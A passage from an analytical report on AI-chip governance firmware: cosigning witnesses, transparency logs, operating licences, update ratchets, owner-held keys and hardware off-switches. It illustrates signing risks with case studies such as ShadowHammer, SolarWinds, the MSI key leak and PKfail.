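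The team tested the prototype with up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on up to 32 machines, with a 200-millisecond round-trip delay between witnesses. The paper's abstract reports that more than 8,000 witnesses could sign in under two seconds, but the detailed results show an average of just over two seconds for 8,192 witnesses and a maximum of under three. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, and a scheme based on shares of one key became impractical beyond about 32. When nearly all the witnesses took part, the signature was under 100 bytes.

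The team also added CoSi to Google's Certificate Transparency log server, which took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's time. They ran only a small test on the public internet, and the slides from their security conference talk still describe the software as experimental (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2016). In 2019, Ford and other cryptographers showed that schemes of this type are vulnerable to the kind of forgery that FROST's second random number prevents.

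A governed chip probably doesn't need thousands of witnesses. Fifteen separate ML-DSA signatures at the highest security level would take about 69 kilobytes, which is manageable for a firmware update, while eight thousand would take 37 megabytes. Unlike Schnorr signatures, ML-DSA signatures would also withstand quantum computers.

### Logs already in use

Google has logged the factory software images of its Pixel phones since the Pixel 6, which it released in 2021. An owner can use a computer to check that the phone's software matches a log entry. The log helps a careful owner detect a secret version, but when Google launched the log, the phone did not require a log entry before installing an update.

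Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, goes further. It is a set of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the hashes of the servers' software in a log and has promised to release the software itself for inspection within 90 days. An iPhone sends its request only to servers that attest that they are running software in the log, so the user's own device makes the check that protects the user's data. A governed chip would have to check its own firmware, even if whoever had physical control of it opposed the check.

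Sigsum, an open-source project with Swedish origins, is closer to what such a chip would need. It logs signed hashes of files and produces a proof that contains an inclusion proof and a tree head signed by witnesses. A device can check this proof offline against a list of witnesses it already trusts. The witnesses confirm only that the log has a single history that keeps growing. They never see the files, so somebody else has to find and examine them.

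Public witnesses can serve several logs through a common protocol, so each log doesn't have to recruit its own. Google engineers have also designed a small dedicated witness device, the Armored Witness. Its own firmware goes into a log, and its boot code checks for proof of that before starting the firmware. This shows that boot code can make the check, though the device is far simpler than an AI accelerator and its owners want the check to succeed.

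### Rule changes that publication does not reveal or stop

Witnesses learn that an update exists, but usually not what it does. The firmware described earlier, with its lists of favoured and restricted chips, is a single file with one version number, so every owner of that model could receive it without any of the witnesses' automatic checks failing. If the vendor stored the lists as hashes of chip identities, an analyst would see that the firmware treated some chips differently, but not whose they were.

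Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses could sign twice, once to confirm they have seen the file and once, possibly later, to confirm they have examined it. A chip could require only the first signature for an urgent security fix and both for a change to the rules. If the source code is public and anyone can compile it into exactly the same file, a practice called reproducible builds, witnesses can also check that the chips will run the code people have read.

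A firmware log also misses rule changes made outside the firmware. If a separate signed settings file or an operating licence sets the cap, that file or licence needs logging too. In one test, a timestamping service built on CoSi hashed each batch of requests into one tree and handled more than 120,000 requests a second, about five times the rate needed for two billion licences a day. Storing a 32-byte hash for each licence would take 64 gigabytes a day. But a log records only what somebody signed, so it would have no entry when a signer punishes an owner by withholding a licence or a security fix.

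The chip's requirement for witnesses is also vulnerable. A firmware update could shorten the list of witnesses or remove the check, and everyone would see that update but none after it. The list therefore needs the same protection as a list of signers, either in fixed hardware or behind a higher threshold.

A phone maker might worry that its witnesses would disappear or demand money to sign, so Syta and colleagues propose letting users install an update with few or no witness signatures if they start it by hand on an unlocked phone. On a governed chip, that exception would defeat the purpose of requiring witnesses, because the owner may be the one who wants to install unpublished firmware. Without the exception, losing too many witnesses would block every update, and chips whose firmware expires would eventually lock down, which is another reason to recruit plenty of witnesses.

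Publication also does little against a government that does not mind its actions being seen. In May 2017 a contributor to a cryptography mailing list suggested logging signatures on software releases, much as Certificate Transparency logs certificates. Leichter (2017) replied in *Blockchained code signing* that this would be "No help at all" if a government ordered Apple to build a modified version and sign it like any other. He thought no technical measure could help then.

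He is right that a log cannot block an open order. The FBI's 2016 demand was public from the start, and witness signatures would not have prevented Apple from complying. But many orders depend on secrecy, and a government that wants to weaken one company's chips quietly may not be willing to do it in public. The slides by Syta and colleagues present this deterrent as the point of the scheme. If any secret order is sure to become public, governments have less reason to issue one. That argument is plausible for phones, whose users would be outraged, but weaker for AI chips, because a government might be happy to announce that it had tightened the limits on a foreign rival.

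Governments may also have honest reasons to keep a rule secret. Some of the checks that Petrie and Aarne describe would use signs such as power use and memory traffic to estimate whether a job breaks the rules. An owner who knew exactly how a check worked could alter a forbidden job until it passed. Petrie and Aarne note that how hard this is to do covertly depends on keeping the method secret, and that secrecy would be difficult to maintain against states and impossible in agreements that rely on openness.

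One compromise is to log only the hash of such firmware, or to release the file after a delay. Owners would then know that a rule had changed and that everyone had received the same file, but they would have to trust the signer about its contents. The log would protect them from being singled out by a different file, but the shared file could still contain a list that singles them out.

### Proving that a party did not sign

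When several states approve updates, each may want to show that it has not secretly signed anything else, such as the extension of an old rule that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns about. Chips running on such an extension could not detect that a newer rule existed. But a state can prove that it signed an update far more easily than it can prove that it did not.

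The device that Aarne and Petrie suggest, which numbers every signature a state's key makes, could supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose the device has made 57 signatures and inspectors ask for all of them. If the state hands over 56, with number 31 missing, it has signed something that it does not want to show. The device would also have to report its current count in a statement that the inspectors could verify, so that the state could not hide its latest signatures.

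The scheme fails if the key exists outside the device, because a copy could sign anything and put any number on it. Even a legitimate backup in a second device would have its own counter, so inspectors would need to know about both devices and get a report from each. That conflicts with the advice to keep several backups in case a key is lost.

A witnessed log would make the problem easier. If chips accept a lifetime extension only when witnesses have signed it into the log, they will reject a secret one. The accused state would no longer need to prove that it had never signed such an extension, because anybody could read the log, which would have only a few entries a year, and confirm that the extension was not there.

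Publishing every signed update also works for chips that stay offline, provided their firmware expires. When the old version expires, the owner must install either the new rules or an extension that rival states can see. The log would give no assurance about chips that lack the witness check, including any that a manufacturer secretly built with a different list of keys.

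## The case for limiting what an update can change

Requiring several signers makes a bad update harder to approve, and requiring a public log makes it harder to hide, but an update that meets both requirements can still change anything in the firmware. Some designs therefore limit what a valid signature can do. The most important limit is the owner's ability to decline an update.

### Voluntary updates

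In the simplest arrangement, the vendor publishes the signed file and owners install it if and when they like. Nvidia planned its location check as an optional software update, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

If updates are voluntary, a signer can offer owners a change but cannot impose one. On the hypothetical chip with the compute cap, every owner would want firmware that doubled the cap, and hardly anyone would install firmware that cut it to a tenth. Voluntary updates therefore protect owners from most hostile changes, but they do little for the government, because owners would willingly install the firmware it worries about.

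*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts voluntary updates where the firmware only reports on the chip's work, because each report shows which version produced it and the reader can tell which rules applied. If an update makes the chip obey a new rule, though, the operator can avoid the rule by not installing the update. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that location tracking should always be on, because a mechanism that somebody can disable cannot show that a chip isn't in a forbidden place. This is a serious problem with smugglers, but less so with a cloud company that has to account for every chip it bought, since a chip that stops reporting gives an auditor a reason to visit.

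Governments could also leave updates voluntary and penalise owners who fall behind. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers this for an agreement between states, in which owners would attest to their firmware version and other states would retaliate against those who fell behind. Unless the chips had rollback protection, a state could attest to the new version and then reload the old one. Even with that protection, it could delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs, and then be the only one able to break the new rule.

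An owner's freedom to decline an update is also worth less if the vendor puts a security fix and a tighter rule in the same file. Refusing the rule then means going without the fix and every later fix that builds on it. A vendor could publish the two separately, but the signature check does not require it to.

### Expiring firmware and operating licences

One way to make updates compulsory is to let firmware expire. An onboard clock would lock the chip down unless the owner installed a newer version in time. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of perhaps one month for the earliest versions, so that bug fixes spread quickly, and longer lifetimes as the firmware matures. Each update would state its own lifetime, so whoever signs it would also decide how soon owners must install the next one.

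The other way is an operating licence, the kind of permission that Foster's promised bill would require. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposes a minimal version, called offline licensing, that a firmware update could add to chips already on sale. Each licence is a small signed file that contains a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a serial number. The chip would use it like this:

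1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any used before, that the allowance is sensible, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If no licence passes, the chip does no computing and asks for one.
4. If one passes, the chip records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
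5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

Petrie's example licence allows $10^{15}$ clock cycles, which would last just under eight days at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second. He roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months to build and a sturdier version six. He infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 already has the security features the design most needs. The design is still a proposal, and he acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat it.

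The chip has to keep a record of used licences that the owner cannot erase. The more secure option in the paper is to use spare fuses, of which Petrie guesses a chip may have tens or hundreds. If each licence burns one fuse and the chip has 100, a five-year life allows one licence every 18 days on average. The chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so each restart would use up another fuse. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request a new licence, tied to a random number, each time it starts.

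The 2024 licence does not mention firmware versions. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options* adds to each licence the lowest version that may run. Suppose a chip runs version 11 and its next licence names version 12. The chip will stop when its current licence expires unless the owner installs version 12, whatever it contains. The licence therefore requires the owner to update, as well as permitting the chip to keep computing.

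If different parties sign the firmware and the licences, each has some control over the other. New firmware stays optional until a licence requires it, and a licence can only require firmware that the firmware signer has already signed. That protection disappears if one party controls both keys.

Offline licensing cannot make an owner install the first firmware version that checks for licences. Petrie suggests requiring that update by law, or making the warranty or easier treatment in future export approvals conditional on it. Owners who refused the update and needed neither the warranty nor the easier treatment could keep using the old firmware.

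### How a signer can disable chips by doing nothing

Chips with voluntary updates keep working if the signer stops issuing them, but chips with compulsory updates do not. A signer might stop without being hostile, because it goes bankrupt, loses its key, falls out with a co-signer or is forbidden to deal with a particular customer. The chip's owner would be unable to tell these causes apart and would have no firmware file to show as evidence.

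An owner's time to react to a cut-off depends on the length of the permission. Suppose each permission lasts $T$ days and owners renew only when one runs out. If the signer stops issuing permissions at a random moment, the average chip runs for another $T/2$ days. A new rule introduced at a random moment also takes $T/2$ days, on average, to bind a chip. Both delays average 45 days with 90-day permissions and 3.5 days with weekly ones. Shortening the period to enforce rules faster therefore gives owners proportionally less warning of a cut-off.

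Owners can stretch the period by saving up licences. An owner with four unused 90-day licences could ignore a new rule for a year, so Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that an owner has used the old ones before issuing more. If the limit counts clock cycles rather than days, an owner could also leave chips idle to save their allowance. Short licences reduce both problems but make more work for operators, especially in data centres with no internet connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending licences in through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so nothing could leak out through it.

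A location rule can give someone the same power without any licence. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that enter a restricted mode unless a trusted server confirms that they are in a permitted place. If each request identifies the chip, whoever runs the server can shut that chip down by not answering. They suggest making requests anonymous and letting chips use servers run by several states. They point out that an operator could undermine anonymity by ignoring all anonymous requests.

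Slowing a chip would do less harm than stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a complete shutdown too drastic, partly because it would disrupt other work on the same system, and proposes hardware that reduces speed gradually. The paper mainly addresses a dangerous AI model running inside a data centre, not a dispute between a chip's owner and the firmware signer. If a chip slowed down instead of stopping when its licence expired, the penalty would be milder, but the signer would still control it.

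O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, envisage licensing only where the risks warrant it or where governments deal with less trusted actors. That would expose fewer owners to a cut-off, but policy would set the limit, so if every chip carried the mechanism, a later government could extend licensing to everyone.

### Rules that can only loosen

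A ratchet is a rule that updates can make more permissive but never stricter. If $A_{\text{old}}$ is the set of jobs that the current firmware allows, the chip should accept new firmware only if

$$A_{\text{old}} \subseteq A_{\text{new}}$$

If the cap is in a data file, fixed code can easily compare the old and new values and reject a lower one. When an update replaces the complete firmware, the chip cannot, in general, check whether the new code will forbid a job that the old code allowed, because no method can work out what every possible program will do.

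Aarne and Petrie point out that voluntary updates also create a ratchet, since owners will install only what benefits them. Owners could also refuse demands that a chip could not recognise as a tightening of the rules, such as firmware that has to contact a server. They would not have to worry that the rules might later become abusive.

A ratchet that lets updates loosen rules but not tighten them would not prevent favouritism, because a vendor could still free one customer from the cap. It would also stop a government from tightening the cap when risks grow. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After three years, a cap of $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations would allow as much as a cap of $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ does today. Keeping the limit as strict as it was originally would mean cutting the cap to $5 \times 10^{20}$, and the ratchet would forbid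 that on every chip already sold.

A government that knows it can never tighten a rule has a reason to start with a very strict one. Aarne and Petrie imagine a government doing this after a major AI incident. The first firmware would ban all work above a moderate amount of computing, and later versions would add exceptions for kinds of job shown to be safe. They think this could be tolerable because almost all existing chips would be unrestricted at the start, and the new chips could go first to data centres that only run approved models.

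They also describe a way to pressure owners who decline later updates. Chips used for research could send advanced models only to chips that can attest to recent firmware. An owner could keep the old version indefinitely but would not receive the newest models.

### A baseline that always runs

Another limit could guarantee a baseline set of computations that no signer can take away. When a permission expires, the chip could fall back to this baseline instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights.

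Petrie and colleagues suggest two kinds of baseline. One allows any computation on a small cluster, provided the chips can confirm how many of them are connected and that the link to the outside world is too slow to join a larger cluster. They reason that malicious actors can always get some unrestricted computing, so restricting small amounts achieves little. The other allows particular jobs of any size that an authority has signed as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. If popular models were on the list, most chips that only run models could operate without a licence, and only developers would need to apply for one.

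The level is hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne mention a fallback that only slows the chip. As a rough calculation, suppose it cuts the invented chip from $10^{15}$ to $10^{14}$ operations a second. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A customer with 10,000 slowed chips would reach that figure in about 116 days. A baseline that allowed full speed but only 64 connected chips would take about five years to reach it, so a limit on cluster size seems much safer than a limit on speed.

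With a baseline, a signer could no longer shut down a small business or a university laboratory completely, or ban small models everywhere. It would matter less if the signers failed to agree on an extension, because everyone's chips would keep doing ordinary work. But Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would still find it unacceptable to indefinitely lose the ability to develop advanced AI.

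The list of approved jobs also creates risks. An approval that nobody can revoke stays valid even if the model turns out to be dangerous. A state that could approve its own jobs could exempt itself from an international rule. Aarne and Petrie also consider any baseline too difficult for the first generation of chips with guarantee processors.

### Rules about future rules

A chip could also contain fixed code that rejects certain kinds of update. For example, the code might reject any cap below $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations or any lifetime shorter than 90 days. This is looser than a ratchet, because signers could tighten a rule as far as these minimums and later relax it. Owners would know when buying the chip the strictest limits an update could impose.

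A simple program must be able to check whether an update stays within the limits. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on rules that favour or disadvantage particular states. Most people would want such a ban, but nobody knows how to write it precisely. A rule that mentions no state could still slow a type of chip that only one state uses. The fixed code also has to control the effective limit. If ordinary firmware does the counting, a signer could leave the cap at its permitted minimum and count each operation ten times, which would cut the real limit to a tenth of that minimum.

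Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, which need no outside rule-maker. An owner would commit a set of chips to certain rules for a fixed time. Other parties could verify the commitment, and even the owner could not cancel it early. Two rival companies could each accept a limit on condition that the other did too. If both made one-year commitments and promised to renew them six months before they ran out, a missed renewal would give the other side six months' warning. Making two such commitments depend on each other would be hard to do on the chips, so the parties might take turns committing a few more chips at a time.

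Binding commitments avoid giving anyone power over an unwilling owner, but they restrain only owners who agree to them. They suit companies or states that want to reassure each other, but they do nothing to stop a smuggler.

### Owner-held keys

If owners could sign their own firmware, a vendor could not replace it without them. OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, works partly this way. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* distinguishes the chip's creator from its owner, whom it defines as whoever may sign the code that the chip runs. The start-up sequence has four stages:

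| Stage | Who signs it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code, fixed in the metal | Nobody | Nobody |
| Extension to the boot code | Creator | Creator |
| First bootloader | Owner | Owner |
| Operating system kernel | Owner | Owner |

The owner has separate keys for signing code, for unlocking the chip before a sale, and for endorsing the next owner. The creator can endorse a new owner for an unlocked chip, but it cannot unlock a chip that somebody owns, so a vendor can't take a chip back by declaring itself the owner.

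According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the extension that checks the owner's signature can change after manufacture if the creator signs the new version. A creator that got a new extension onto the chip could leave that check out. OpenTitan also lets a manufacturer fix the owner permanently, but the extension then contains the owner's keys, so a new extension could replace those too.

Owners could use their keys to remove a governance rule, so owner-held keys are suitable only for the parts of the firmware that contain no such rules. The creator's layer could hold the compute cap, and the owner would control everything above it. The vendor then could not alter the owner's software through its ordinary updates, and it would sign far less code.

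OpenTitan defines the owner as whoever holds the signing keys, who need not be the company that bought the chip. A regulator could be the owner instead, with its keys fixed at the factory, and sign the rules while the buyer only used the machine. The vendor would then have no control over the rules, apart from its power over the extension, but the buyer would have no more control than before.

### Checks in fixed hardware

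A firmware update cannot change a check built into a chip's circuits. The embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025 would build its licence checks into the circuits, in thousands of small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors on a chip with 80 billion, such as the H100.

The blocks check licences against a public key that the manufacturer builds into the circuit pattern. In the 2024 firmware design, by contrast, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, where the firmware signer could replace it. With the key in the circuits, a chipmaker could not use an update to exempt a favoured customer from licensing, and neither could a thief with the firmware signing key.

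Whoever holds the private key that matches the one in the circuits can still stop any chip by not issuing a licence. The hard-wired key therefore moves the authority over whether the chip runs from the firmware signer to the licence signer. It also narrows that authority, since a licence in the basic design only adds to an allowance. Petrie suggests that later versions could approve particular models or log the chip's activity, which would widen the authority again.

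The firmware signer also keeps the power to stop the chip. Petrie suggests a small processor on the chip could carry random numbers out of the blocks and licences back in. If the vendor's firmware ran that processor, the vendor could block the traffic and the blocks would shut down. The chip would then need both signers' cooperation to work, which helps a government that wants control but leaves the owner dependent on two parties.

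The licence signer could also make updates compulsory, even though the blocks do not check the firmware version. It could require an attestation before issuing each licence and refuse any chip not running the newest release. The owner would face the same choice as under a licence that names a minimum version, and no limit inside the chip would prevent this.

No chip has these blocks yet. Ansari describes on-chip metering, including this design, as plausible but lacking a working prototype, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough chips have it. In his view, the number of blocks strengthens the design, but it is weakened by their exposure across the chip's surface without a single tamper-proof boundary. The design would not affect older chips, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects to run for years with few or no guarantees.

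### Patching under each limit

Each of these limits makes some flaw harder to fix. Whether that matters depends on whom the flaw hurts. The owner will want to fix a flaw that lets attackers steal the owner's data, but will want to keep one that lets the owner escape a rule.

| Design | Flaw that exposes the owner to attackers | Flaw that lets the owner escape the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring firmware, or licences with a minimum version | Signer can force a fix | Signer can force a fix |
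| Voluntary updates | Owner installs the fix | Remains unless the owner agrees |
| Baseline | Owner can agree to a fix | Remains unless the owner agrees |
| Owner-held keys | Owner signs the fix for its own layers | Remains if the owner signs the layer with the rule |
| Fixed hardware | Remains | Remains |

Suppose the compute cap has a bug that leaves jobs shorter than a second uncounted. Owners could avoid the cap by splitting their work into short jobs. The fix would forbid something the old firmware allowed, so a true ratchet would reject it because it tightens the rules. If updates were voluntary, owners would decline the fix. Aarne and Petrie mention this as a potentially significant drawback of not forcing updates.

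Rollback protection does not stop a chip from using a flawed release if nobody raises the chip's minimum version. Petrie warns that a single flawed release can stay in use indefinitely this way, and so recommends thorough testing before every release. A licence that requires the repaired version would end use of the flawed one within one licence period, which is the best argument for compulsory updates.

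A bug in the baseline could be worse. If the check on cluster size missed one network port, an owner could join many small clusters into a large one. The owner would then gain more computing by letting the licence lapse than by renewing it, so withholding the licence would no longer be a penalty. Petrie and Aarne concede that nobody could repair such a flaw without the owner's cooperation.

Nobody can repair fixed hardware, but the embedded off-switch uses thousands of blocks, which avoids the single point of failure that Nvidia objected to in kill switches. Petrie would also build several different designs into each chip, some resistant to quantum computers, so that one broken algorithm would not unlock everything.

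Adding designs to a chip protects the government but increases the risk to the owner, because an attacker has to defeat all of them, while a serious fault in any one could stop legitimate work. Suppose, with odds invented for illustration, that a chip has three designs, each with an independent 10% chance that attackers get past it and a 1% chance of a fault that blocks permitted use. The chance that attackers defeat all three is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one wrongly blocks the owner rises to about 3%. Petrie expects chipmakers to control such faults with the methods they already use for other circuits, and those methods work well on most chips.

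It would help if a signer could force owners to install repairs but not new rules, but both arrive as new code, and the chip has no general way to tell them apart. The separate guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would partly solve this. The accelerator's maker could patch the accelerator's firmware as often as necessary without touching the rules, and owners could accept those patches without fearing a lower cap. The guarantee processor would need patches too, and anyone who could force them through could also rewrite the rules, but it would run much less code, so it should need them less often.

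## How vendors have lost control of what they sign

People who call a firmware signing key an ordinary risk assume that vendors keep control of what they sign. During the dispute over CLEAR, Matthew Green objected that signing keys leak all the time. In some known incidents, intruders used a vendor's signing system or stole its keys. In others, the vendor unknowingly signed harmful code, or a device accepted code the vendor had never signed. Most of these incidents involved ordinary PCs, and none involved an AI chip with a governance rule. The nearest match involved a limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into its graphics cards.

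### ShadowHammer

In 2018, the Taiwanese company ASUS was the world's fifth-largest PC maker. Most of its computers came with Live Update, a program that fetched new drivers, applications and motherboard firmware from ASUS's servers. Between June and November 2018, some of the files on those servers came from intruders, who had taken an ASUS program from 2015, put their own code into it without changing its size, and obtained a valid ASUS signature for the result.

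The fullest account is *Operation ShadowHammer*, by Kaspersky, the Russian security company that discovered the attack. More than 57,000 Kaspersky customers had installed the altered program, but its malicious code did almost nothing on nearly all their machines. The code hashed the MAC address of each network adapter, an identifier that the adapter's manufacturer assigns, and compared the result with a list inside the file. If it found a match, it fetched more code from a server whose name imitated ASUS's. Otherwise it made no network connections, which helped to hide it.

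Kaspersky collected 230 versions of the file, with 14 different lists of 8 to 307 entries. Together the lists contained just over 600 addresses. Some entries paired two addresses for one machine, so there may have been fewer than 600 targets, but there may also be lists that Kaspersky never saw. The company does not know who the targets were or how the intruders learned their addresses. The intruders' server had shut down before the discovery, so the researchers never got the code it sent to the chosen machines.

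The imaginary firmware with lists of favoured and restricted chips works the same way. One validly signed file can go to everybody and treat a few machines differently. ShadowHammer's lists contained only hashes, but Kaspersky recovered all the addresses behind them, because a MAC address has only 48 bits and a computer can try the likely values. If each chip's identity had 128 random bits, a hashed list would not reveal which chips were on it unless the vendor published which chip had which number.

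Nobody knows how many computers received the file. Kaspersky (2019) estimated more than a million in its press release, but The Register's *Spyware sneaks into 'million-ish' Asus PCs via poisoned software updates, says Kaspersky* (2019) explains that this is an extrapolation from the 57,000 affected Kaspersky customers. CERT-EU's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), an advisory from the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, gives about 500,000. The higher figure implies that about 6% of affected owners used Kaspersky's products, and the lower one about 11%. Kaspersky's customers are not a random sample of ASUS owners, so either estimate could be far off. Symantec, an American competitor, found the file on at least 13,000 of its own customers' machines, which confirms the attack but does not establish the total.

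Kaspersky found the altered program on 29 January 2019, seven to eight months after it first went out and about two months after distribution stopped. Some users had been suspicious much earlier. In June 2018 people on Reddit discussed a "critical" ASUS update that had no name or version number, and in September an official ASUS account advised another puzzled user to run a virus scan. Some who looked into it found a valid ASUS signature and were reassured.

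How the intruders got the signatures is still unclear. Kaspersky thinks they either copied ASUS's certificates with their keys or used a machine on ASUS's network that had them installed. CNCF, an open-source software foundation that keeps a catalogue of such attacks, concludes that they had access to at least the update system and the signing key. ASUS's normal releases in those months carried a signature from a stricter type of certificate, whose key must be kept in a hardware device. None of the intruders' files had that signature, and Kaspersky believes they could not get at the device. They used two ordinary ASUS certificates instead. The hardware device seems to have protected its own key, but that did not help because Windows also accepted signatures made with less protected keys. A chip with several valid keys would have the same weakness.

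On 1 February 2019, ASUS gave Kaspersky an archive of every version of Live Update since the start of 2018. None of the files was infected. An auditor who examined only that archive would have missed the more than 200 other files with ASUS's signature that were in circulation. If the computers had refused any file without proof of publication in a transparency log, the extra files would have had to appear in public next to the real releases.

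ASUS was slow to deal with the certificates. About a month after Kaspersky's warning, it released new software signed with one of the two certificates the intruders had used. ASUS had also used the two to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files, so revoking them would have cast doubt on those files too. When the story broke on 25 March, The Register reported that ASUS had not warned its customers. The next day ASUS (2019) acknowledged "a sophisticated attack on our Live Update servers" that had reached a small number of devices. It released version 3.6.8 with extra verification and encryption, offered a tool to check for infection, and said it was contacting affected users. CRN's *Asus Response To 'ShadowHammer' Hack* criticizes the company for never explaining why the attack succeeded.

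In 2016, ASUS settled US Federal Trade Commission charges about the security of its routers, cloud storage and firmware update tool by agreeing to 20 years of independent audits. The audits did not prevent the misuse of its signatures two years later.

Official action came nearly seven years after the attack became public. On 17 December 2025 the attack was added to the public catalogue of software flaws as MITRE's *CVE-2025-59374* (2025). The entry, filed by ASUS, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The same day CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. According to Arghire's *CISA Warns of Exploited Flaw in Asus Update Tool*, federal agencies had three weeks to deal with the flaw, and CISA urged them to stop using the tool.

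The listing refers to the 2018 attack, not a new one. ASUS states in the entry that no supported product is affected and that support for Live Update ended in October 2021, though Arghire reports that the company announced the end of support only in December 2025. He attributes the attack to APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group also known as Barium. In 2019 Kaspersky had said only that Barium was probably connected.

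ShadowHammer was an attack through ASUS Live Update, a PC update tool, not through chip firmware. The tool also delivered motherboard firmware, but Kaspersky found tampering only in the tool itself. Windows checked the tampered files against an ASUS certificate, which a GPU would not accept for its firmware. But an intruder with access to a chipmaker's signing system would have the same power over its chips as the ShadowHammer attackers had over ASUS computers.

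After the attack, Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip's escrow, told The Register that people were still far better off keeping their machines up to date, because the chance of a malicious update from a vendor was small and the chance of attack on an unpatched machine was close to 100%. Schneier (2019), in *Malware Installed in Asus Computers through Hacked Update Process*, was gloomier, noting that such attacks co-opt the mechanisms people need to trust for their security. Blaze's comparison assumes that the owner wants the security fixes, so a government can't use it to estimate how often someone might sign firmware that frees an owner from a rule.

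### Harmful code that vendors signed themselves

The Register wrote that Kaspersky had found similar code in the firmware of three other vendors, but the full report describes signed programs, mainly video games from companies in Thailand and South Korea. The harmful code entered these games when the developers compiled them. Kaspersky found a tampered copy of a Microsoft development tool that added the code when it built one particular program. The games companies could then sign the infected games as their own work. Kaspersky could not tell how the tool had got onto the developers' machines.

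The same thing happened on a much larger scale at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors the networks of large organisations. From February 2020, intruders altered one of Orion's source files each time the company's build server compiled the program. The stored source code stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the change. SolarWinds signed the altered versions with its genuine key and began releasing them to customers in late March. Up to 18,000 organisations installed one.

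FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the altered code in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own offices, almost nine months after the first altered updates went out. In February 2021 the White House said that the intruders had gone further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The American government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

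The intruders did not need SolarWinds' key, so a better hardware security module would have made no difference. A public log would not have helped much either, because every customer received the same file under an ordinary version number. Comparing the source with the compiled program did reveal the altered code, but nobody outside the company could make that comparison. SolarWinds later began compiling each release on several separate systems and comparing the results.

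In 2026 a similar attack reached users of DAEMON Tools, a Windows program for opening disk images. According to Kaspersky's *Popular DAEMON Tools software compromised* (2026), installers on the developer's website had contained a backdoor since 8 April and carried the developer's valid signature. Somebody must therefore have altered the program before it was signed or had access to the signing itself. Kaspersky noticed the backdoor in early May. The company saw several thousand attempted infections in more than 100 countries, but the intruders sent further code to only about a dozen machines, in government, science, manufacturing and retail.

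As with ShadowHammer, the attackers were interested in very few of the people who installed the file. ShadowHammer carried its list of targets inside the file, where an analyst could read it, while the DAEMON Tools intruders profiled infected machines and then picked some by hand. Techzine's *Popular Daemon Tools utility exploited in supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the chosen machines were in Russia, Belarus and Thailand, and that this was the fourth such attack Kaspersky had investigated that year, after eScan, Notepad++ and CPU-Z.

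On a governed chip, a signer could copy the second method by shipping firmware that fetches its rules from a server. An analyst who disassembled the firmware would find the request but no list of owners, so they could not tell which owners would get favourable rules.

### Leaked keys

MSI, another Taiwanese PC maker, announced in April 2023 that intruders had broken into its systems. A criminal group demanded money and then published stolen files. In May the security company Binarly found that the files included firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard is a version of secure boot for PCs that stores the key's hash in fuses.

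This leak was much worse than the loss of a Windows certificate because MSI could not replace the hash fused into computers it had already sold. Those computers will accept firmware signed with the leaked keys for as long as the hardware works. Researchers have not publicly linked any attack to the keys. A thief would have to get the firmware onto a victim's PC, which is difficult to do remotely. That obstacle would disappear on a governed chip, because the owner has physical access to it and may be the thief's customer.

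In July 2024, Binarly reported a different failure, which it called PKfail. A PC's platform key controls the list of keys that decide which operating systems the machine may start. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware code to PC makers, included a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST" in its code. It expected each manufacturer to replace the key, but many never did. Hundreds of models from well-known brands went on sale with test keys, in firmware dating from 2012 to 2024, and the private half of one key had turned up in a public code repository.

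The PC makers affected by PKfail had never taken control of a key their products relied on, so the failure required no break-in at any of them. A regulator inspecting their vaults would have missed the problem because the dangerous key was not there. Anyone could have found it by reading the key out of a new PC and comparing it with the label. Governed chips would need the same check at the factory and again on samples bought in shops.

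In August 2026 Mozilla replaced a key that signed some Linux versions of its Firefox browser and Thunderbird mail program, after an unencrypted copy ended up by mistake in a private code repository. According to Xakep's *Mozilla отзывает GPG-ключ подписи для Firefox и Thunderbird* (2026), only a small group of staff could open the repository, and they already had legitimate access to the key. Mozilla found no sign in its logs that anyone else had seen it, but did not say how long the copy had been there.

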